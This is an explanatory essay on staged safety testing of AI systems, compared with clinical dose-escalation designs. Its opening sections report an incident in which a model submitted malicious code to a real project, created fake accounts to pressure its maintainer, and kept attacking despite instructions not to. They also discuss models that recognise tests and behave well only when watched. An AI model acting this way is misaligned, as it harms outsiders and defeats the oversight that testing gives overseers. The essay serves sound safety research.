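The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem after an incident in July 2026. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity exercise, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. The exercise ran with internet access, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting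 incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's account, tested whether other models would do the same. It put eight models through 100 simulated exercises, two to five times each. Harm here is the probability that a model tries to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

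| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason given when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
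| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Among the Claude models, harm rises from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and falls sharply in the three later models. Among OpenAI's models, it only rises. The two scores of 0% have different explanations, given in the last column. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. In this respect GPT-5.5 is like Phi in its first ten steps, and a more capable later model might succeed. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the model's text-length limit before the exercise ended.

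The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say that they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. A system could also behave well in tests to conceal what it would do elsewhere, in which case its results would not predict its behaviour in use.

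Neither better understanding nor test recognition explains Wu and Tang's dip well. Their models stopped cheating because it earned nothing, and a measure of test awareness inside the models rose moderately in Phi but stayed largely flat in Llama over training. Before choosing between the two explanations, testers should rule out the possibility that the system hasn't yet found a way of doing harm that works.

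### Telling the two apart

A model can evidently give the right answer about a situation and still act wrongly in it, so asking what it understands is not enough. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation, adding up to 16 clarifications to the notes that Mythos 5 carried over from its earlier work, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four clarifications, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the notes also contained an instruction not to attack, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

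Testers can instead separate the runs in which the system mentions a test from those in which it doesn't. Suppose a new model never attacks in 300 runs but mentions a test in 90% of them. Together, the 300 runs put its attack rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The 30 runs in which it doesn't mention a test only put its attack rate in such runs below about 10%. That is much weaker evidence of safety, though a rate below 10% would still be a large improvement on Mythos 5's 60%.

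This method misses cases where a system recognizes a test without mentioning it. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted the idea, but the 2% figure could equally be an underestimate.

A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may hold back, while one that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more freely. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% figure might overstate what it would do to real people. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) found a similar split in Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of ability than as tests of safety. A single score for test awareness would hide this difference.

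A better experiment removes the signs of a test and keeps the task the same. If harm stays low without the signs, better understanding is the more likely explanation, but if harm jumps, the model more likely recognized the test. Removing the signs takes care. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker when it takes a situation for a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment reduced the marker much less, presumably because a deployed system can still be under evaluation.

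Researchers can also intervene inside the network by adding or removing the pattern of activity associated with test awareness. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this on a 49-billion-parameter version of Llama. Strengthening the pattern cut measured self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%, while suppressing it changed almost nothing. Awareness could therefore lower the score, but it doesn't seem to have done so in the original test, where the model hardly ever mentioned being evaluated. Suppressing the pattern would be more informative in newer models that often mention being evaluated.

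Even then, a change in behaviour would not prove that test recognition was responsible. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the altered pattern may overlap with whatever makes the model refuse requests. Suppressing the pattern could then increase harm by weakening refusals. Researchers would need to show that the same intervention leaves refusals unchanged when the model has no reason to suspect a test.

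Results from differently designed tests also help, because a real improvement should not depend heavily on who runs the test. So far, the measured improvement does. Anthropic's pre-release tests rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in general behaviour, but AISI later found attack rates of 60% for Mythos 5 and 8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also replicated an incident involving Mythos 5 in simulation and found that the newer models still did harm "at concerning rates". eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs for Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Harm fell to less than half in that test and to about a two-hundredth in AISI's. Both tests suggest some improvement, but a team that extrapolated from AISI's figures alone would expect far less harm than Anthropic found.

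Behaviour in ordinary use would be the most direct evidence, since nobody has to disguise a test. Developers could compare the rate of harmful events in their records of real work with the rate in tests of the same kind of task, but they would have difficulty finding enough comparable cases. Anthropic considers this kind of misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where users don't instruct the model to carry out a cyberattack, so even a very large number of harmless conversations might be little evidence of how it would act when given that instruction.

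## What stepwise escalation does when harm reverses or jumps

A stepwise plan can fail when harm falls and later returns, or when it stays negligible and then jumps. We can calculate how often this happens under the 3+3 design, because its decision to move up from a setting depends only on the results there. If the harm rate is *p*, the team moves up when three outputs are all harmless, or when exactly one is harmful and the next three are all harmless. The probability of moving up is therefore

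(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵.

### Three harm curves under the 3+3 rule

Suppose testers apply this rule to five settings of an AI system and want to keep harm, the probability of a specified harmful event, at or below 20%. They choose the setting just below the one that stops the trial, or the last setting if nothing stops it. For three invented curves, the table gives each setting's harm rate and the share of trials in which testers choose it.

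| Setting | Gradual: harm | Gradual: chosen | Sudden: harm | Sudden: chosen | Reversing: harm | Reversing: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 2% | 40% |
| 2 | 3% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 8% | 27% | 1% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 1% | 91% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 (strongest) | 45% | 15% | 60% | 8% | 1% | 54% |

The rule works moderately well on the gradual curve. It selects setting 4, the strongest one within the limit, in half the trials and a weaker setting in about a third. But in 15% of trials it approves setting 5, where nearly half of all outputs are harmful.

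On the sudden curve, 99.5% of trials reach the last setting, because the first four show no warning signs. Most then step back to setting 4, the right choice, but they produce 2.3 harmful outputs on average at setting 5, and even one might be a disaster.

The reversing curve causes two other failures. About 40% of trials stop at setting 2 and choose setting 1, so they never reach setting 5, which is half as harmful. The other 60% wrongly clear setting 2. Most of these go on to choose setting 5, the safest setting, but a team that believed harm was monotone would then also consider setting 2 safe. About 6% of trials stop at setting 3 and retreat to setting 2, which raises the harm rate from 10% to 25%.

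Some versions of the rule would test setting 2 again before choosing it, bringing the total there to six outputs, and would accept it only if at most one was harmful. Setting 2 would still pass 89% of the time.

Larger test runs would solve only part of this. With 3,000 outputs per setting, testers would always notice the 25% harm rate at setting 2, so they would never clear it, but they would also never find the safer settings beyond it. On the sudden curve, they would correctly clear four settings and then produce about 1,800 harmful outputs at the fifth. They could avoid most of those by running outputs one at a time and stopping at the first harmful one, provided they recognize harm immediately.

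### A death at a dose that others had tolerated

Escalation by cohort also treats patients as interchangeable. Norris (2020), in *Retrospective analysis of a fatal dose-finding trial*, argues that this makes it inherently unsafe. The trial tested AFM11, a drug that directs the immune system's T cells against cancer cells, in 17 adults with leukaemia. The six cohorts had weekly target doses of 2, 6, 20, 60, 180 and 400 nanograms per kilogram, and patients received about a third of the target in their first week.

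In the fifth cohort, four of the five patients took 180 nanograms with no toxicity, and the other had a dose-limiting toxicity. The sixth cohort started at 130 nanograms. One of its three patients later tolerated 400, one had a dose-limiting toxicity in the first week, and one died in the first week.

The fatal dose was therefore lower than a dose that four earlier patients had taken without trouble. Patients may have tolerated very different amounts, so this doesn't mean that toxicity fell as the dose rose. The fifth cohort's starting dose of 60 might also have prepared those patients for 180, though Norris's model ignores the timing of doses.

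In that model, each patient has a personal threshold for each grade of toxicity, from grade 1 (mild) to grade 5 (death), and each threshold is a fixed multiple of the one before. The best estimate of this multiple was about 1.3. Grade 5 is four steps above grade 1, so the fatal dose is only about three times the dose that causes the first symptoms. Most of the trial's dose increases were also threefold, so a single increase could take a patient from no symptoms to nearly a fatal dose.

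Using only the first five cohorts, the model estimates that the risk of death at the sixth cohort's starting dose was above 16% per patient. At 16%, the chance of at least one death among three patients is 41%. Norris concludes that the investigators could have foreseen the death. That may be too strong, because Norris built the model after the event and acknowledges that it needs strong assumptions to get much from 17 patients. But the trial's own results were little reassurance, because five patients in a row would all survive 42% of the time at a 16% risk.

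Norris prefers titration, in which doctors raise each patient's dose separately and watch how that patient reacts. For AI systems, the counterpart would be a separate setting for each kind of task. Suppose a test run has 600 outputs, 30 for each of 20 kinds of task, and all are harmless. Testers can then be 95% confident that the average harm rate is below 0.5%, but the rate for any one kind could still be almost 10%. To get the 0.5% limit for each kind, they would need 600 harmless outputs per kind, or 12,000 in total.

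### Trials without a full ordering of doses

Trial statisticians have developed designs for cases where they can't rank every dose by toxicity. In one, the partial-order continual reassessment method, the team lists several possible rankings, fits the usual rising curve under each, and chooses the next dose using the ranking that best explains the results so far.

*Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* (Patel, Brock and colleagues, 2024) describes the method's use in ADePT-DDR, a trial that adds a drug to radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Two of the trial's six dose levels give the same total dose, one as 40 milligrams twice a day for 20 days and the other as 80 milligrams twice a day for 10 days. Nobody knows which is more toxic, so the team gives each of the two possible rankings a prior probability of one half.

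The target is a 25% risk of dose-limiting toxicity. In simulations where one dose had exactly that risk and the others had clearly different risks, the design picked the right dose in 43 to 78% of trials. When the risks rose by only 5 percentage points per level, it picked the right dose in about 30% of trials.

*Applying the Partial Order Continual Reassessment Method to High‐Dimensional Treatment Combinations* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method's list of rankings must include at least one that puts every dose safer than the target before it and every more toxic dose after it. The order within each group doesn't matter. Without such a ranking, the trial can get stuck at the wrong dose however many patients it enrols. The full list quickly becomes too long to use. Two drugs with two levels each and a third with three levels make 12 combinations, which already allow 2,163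 rankings.

Each ranking still assumes that toxicity rises along it. *Bayesian model averaging for partial ordering continual reassessment methods* (Kovačević, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the estimates can jump illogically when the favoured ranking changes from one cohort to the next. Averaging over all the listed rankings makes this rarer. The designs have also been slow to spread, according to *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* (Mozgunov, Jaki and colleagues, 2022), which proposed one for a trial that varied both drug combinations and schedules.

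Nonparametric designs, such as the one by Tang and colleagues, don't assume a formula for the dose-toxicity curve, but they still assume that toxicity never falls as the dose rises. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (2026) makes the same assumption, although it builds flexible curves out of decision trees. Such designs can fit a sudden onset of toxicity after it has occurred, but they can't represent a reversal.

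Other designs judge toxicity and efficacy together, mainly because efficacy may level off or decline at high doses. Most still assume that toxicity rises with dose. *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes no assumption about efficacy but uses a rising one-parameter curve for toxicity. Its algorithm starts by trying every dose once, which for an AI system would mean running the strongest setting before having any evidence about it. *crm12comb*, a software package for drug combinations, assumes that both toxicity and efficacy rise with the dose of each drug when the others stay fixed.

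Mozgunov and Jaki (2018) go furthest in *An information-theoretic Phase I/II design for molecularly targeted agents*, with a design that scores each treatment by a trade-off between efficacy and toxicity and doesn't assume that either is monotone. The design still depends on choosing the right trade-off. *Statistical Operating Characteristics of Current Early Phase Dose Finding Designs* (2024) compared several designs of this general type in simulations and found that their relative performance depended on the true shape of the curves. A team therefore has to guess the shape to choose a design.

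These statisticians rely on rankings and curves because they have only a few dozen patients and must use results from one dose to judge another. AI testers with thousands of outputs per setting can measure harm directly at each setting they test, without a ranking.

### Clearing each setting on its own evidence

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this. The testers judge each setting using only its own results. They start from the hypothesis that harm at that setting is above the limit, and they clear the setting only if results as good as theirs would have a low probability, say 5% or less, under that hypothesis.

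Testing many settings normally raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by fixing the order of the tests in advance and stopping at the first failure. Testers can wrongly clear a setting only if they clear the first over-limit setting in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The overall chance of wrongly clearing any setting is therefore at most 5%, regardless of the number of settings or the shape of the harm curve. *When to Forget* (2026) uses the same procedure on policies that decide how AI agents edit their working context. It controls two kinds of risk at 20% each without assuming that either is monotone.

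The order affects only how far the testers get. On the reversing curve, with a limit of 5%, they would clear setting 1, fail setting 2 and stop. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points if the testers divide the 5% among those points. Testers who started at settings 1 and 4, with 2.5% each, could clear settings 1, 4 and 5. But the method was made for adjusting a trained model's predictions on stored data, where trying a bad setting hurts nobody. When a test can do harm, testers who start at setting 4 run it with no evidence that it is safe.

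Retreating also requires care, because the step limit for a quantilizer works only in one direction. Halving *q* at most doubles harm, but doubling *q* can raise it from zero to 50%, as in the earlier example with tampered programs. A team that finds a problem should therefore retreat only to a setting it has already tested, and should test again there. *Dose finding ≠ dose escalation*, a post on the statistician John D. Cook's website, points out that Bayesian trial designs can likewise reverse an earlier verdict that a dose is safe.

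A new test matters even more if the team retreats by retraining instead of restoring the saved version that passed.

### A test plan for a quantilizer

With a frozen base policy, testers can combine these rules with the step limit. Suppose the harm rate must stay at or below 1%. Testers start at *q* = 1 and sample 600 outputs. If all are harmless, the harm rate at that setting is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. Halving *q* can at most double this rate, so it should be within 1% at *q* = 0.5. They sample another 600 outputs, halve *q* again if all are harmless, and stop at the first harmful output. The same plan works for best-of-n if they double *n* at each step.

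Each 95% limit can be wrong up to 5% of the time. If ten limits are independent, the chance that all ten are correct can be as low as about 60%. A team that wants to publish a reliable limit for every setting would therefore need larger test runs.

Keeping the system below 1% harm is easier. To reach a setting with more than 1% harm, the testers must first see 600 harmless outputs at the setting before it, where harm has to be above 0.5%. The chance of this is less than 5%, whether the plan has ten steps or a hundred, provided the testers stop at the first failure. If they allowed themselves three attempts at each setting, the chance of passing one with 0.5% harm would rise to about 14%.

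Stopping at a single harmful output also makes the plan very strict. A setting with a harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail 45% of the time. Testers can fix this with a larger run of 2,000 outputs that accepts up to four harmful ones. A setting with 0.5% harm then still has less than a 5% chance of passing, while one with 0.1% passes about 95% of the time.

Stricter limits require more testing. To keep harm below one in a million, testers need about six million harmless outputs at every step. If each output took a minute, 1,000 copies of the system could produce them in about four days. If each were a task that took a full day, the same 1,000 copies would need about 16 years for one step.

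The plan also assumes that the quantilizer chooses once per run. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. With 40 choices per run, as in the robot-arm experiment, halving *q* could make a harmful sequence up to 2⁴⁰ times as likely. To at most double that likelihood with each reduction, testers would have to lower *q* by about 1.7% at a time, which would take 40 times as many steps.

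### Capping a trained policy

A newly trained policy has no built-in step limit, but developers can impose one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a reference policy whose harm is within the allowed limit and a new policy optimized by any method. It caps the new policy's probability of each output at *c* times the reference policy's probability, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

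Suppose the reference policy produces a harmful output one time in a million, and training has raised this to 62%. With *c* = 10, the cap cuts the probability of the harmful output to 10 in a million. If the cap doesn't affect the harmless outputs, their probabilities still total 38%, and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1 raises the harm rate to about 26 in a million. Developers can apply the cap without retraining by drawing outputs from the new policy and randomly rejecting some of those whose probability has risen more than the cap allows.

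To choose the cap *c*, Prinster and colleagues start with a small value and increase it. At each value, they estimate harm by reweighting outputs from the reference policy and add an allowance in case the next output is as bad as possible. They stop before the estimate exceeds the limit. If none of the *N* reference outputs was harmful and the cap removes little of the new policy, the estimate is roughly *c*/*N*, so a cap of 10 with a 1% limit requires about 1,000 reference outputs.

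An earlier method, conformal risk control, searches in the opposite direction and accepts the most aggressive setting that passes, which is valid if harm is monotone. In synthetic tests with non-monotone harm, it exceeded the target, while the new search from the safe end did not. The new guarantee depends instead on stability, meaning that the chosen setting shouldn't change much if one data point is replaced. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains that monotonicity is only one way to ensure this stability.

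Prinster and colleagues tested the cap on a small language model that proposed sequences in a simulated version of molecular design. Without the cap, more than 80% of the proposals soon broke the design rules. The cap let the developers control this share, and moderate caps slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Breaking a rule in this experiment only wasted an attempt, so the result doesn't establish that the method can control rare and serious harm.

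The guarantee also requires that the reference policy be within the limit, that the developers can calculate how likely each policy is to produce a given output, and that the mix of tasks stay the same. It covers average harm across tasks, so harm on some kinds of task may far exceed the limit. In practice, Prinster and colleagues also approximate the weights that the theory requires.

A cap becomes restrictive when the new policy is very different from the reference. At a distance of about 10 nats, a typical output is 22,000 times as likely as under the reference, so a cap of 10 accepts it only once in 2,200 attempts. The resulting system is safe but has lost most of what training added.

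### Where no stepwise rule helps

Some harm is irreversible, and the quantilizer plan can stop only after the first harmful output has occurred. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a test of six million runs has a 99.8% chance of causing it. Testers therefore can't use live runs to confirm that the risk of a catastrophe is tolerably low. They need an environment where harmful actions have no real effect, but the system may recognize that environment as a test.

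**Delayed** harm may appear only after the team has moved on, as fialuridine's liver damage did. ADePT-DDR partly addresses this by following patients for a year after treatment. A patient without toxicity counts as 60% of a full observation after eight weeks, 80% after twelve and 100% after a year. This lets the trial continue before the year is over, but if most of the toxicity came late, the early weights would make a dose look safer than it is. An AI team that waited twelve weeks after each of ten steps would need more than two years, and would still miss harm that took longer than twelve weeks to appear.

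The plan fails when harm goes undetected, even if the harm is common. If a detector catches half of all harmful outputs, 600 outputs with no alarm show only that the actual harm rate is below 1%, so the rate at the next setting could reach 2%. If the detector catches one in ten, that rate could reach 10%. Demski and Garrabrant ask how designers are supposed to estimate a base policy's expected error. Testing can estimate only the errors that testers recognize, so it can't account for a system that waits until testing is over to do harm.

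**Trained policies without a cap** are the remaining case, because the results for one trained model don't bound the harm from the next, even if β has barely changed.

### Why small steps still beat one large step

For an ideal quantilizer, we can calculate the advantage of small steps over the single large jump that John Schulman warned against on LessWrong. Suppose testers want to reach *q* = 1/1,024 with a harm limit of 1%, and they run a stronger setting only after results from a weaker one put the stronger setting's harm within that limit. The table shows how many harmless outputs they need.

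| Number of steps | Factor by which *q* shrinks per step | Harmless outputs per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 307,200 | 307,200 |
| 2 | 32 | 9,600 | 19,200 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 810 | 5,700 |
| 10 | 2 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 420 | 8,500 |

A single leap takes about 50 times as much testing as ten halvings. To justify the leap, testers have to rule out harm in the base policy at a rate of about one in 100,000. With smaller steps, harm that grows with optimization becomes more common along the way and so easier to detect. Very small steps waste effort, because each needs its own test run and rules out little.

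Small steps also make some sudden increases in harm gradual. With an ideal quantilizer, harm can rise from 1% to 60% only if *q* shrinks at least sixtyfold. A team that halved *q* at each step would test at least five settings between those two rates. If harm doubled at each step, the team would see rates of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32%, and with a 1% limit it would stop long before 60%.

If the jump is real, as it may be between two trained models, small steps won't prevent it. But a team that changes one thing at a time and tests each version before wide release is more likely to find the jump in a test than in a product used by millions. It also has a recent version to restore and knows which change caused the jump. A team that changes model size, training time and β together would have to work out the cause.

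The reversing curve is the best case for a leap, since going straight from setting 1 to setting 5 would avoid all the dangerous settings. But the team would need to know in advance that setting 5 was safe. Otherwise, a leap of unknown size could just as easily end at setting 2. A cautious team would stop early and lose the benefits of the stronger settings. It could then find and fix the failure that causes the peak, or test the stronger settings in isolation, where a harmful one would do little damage.
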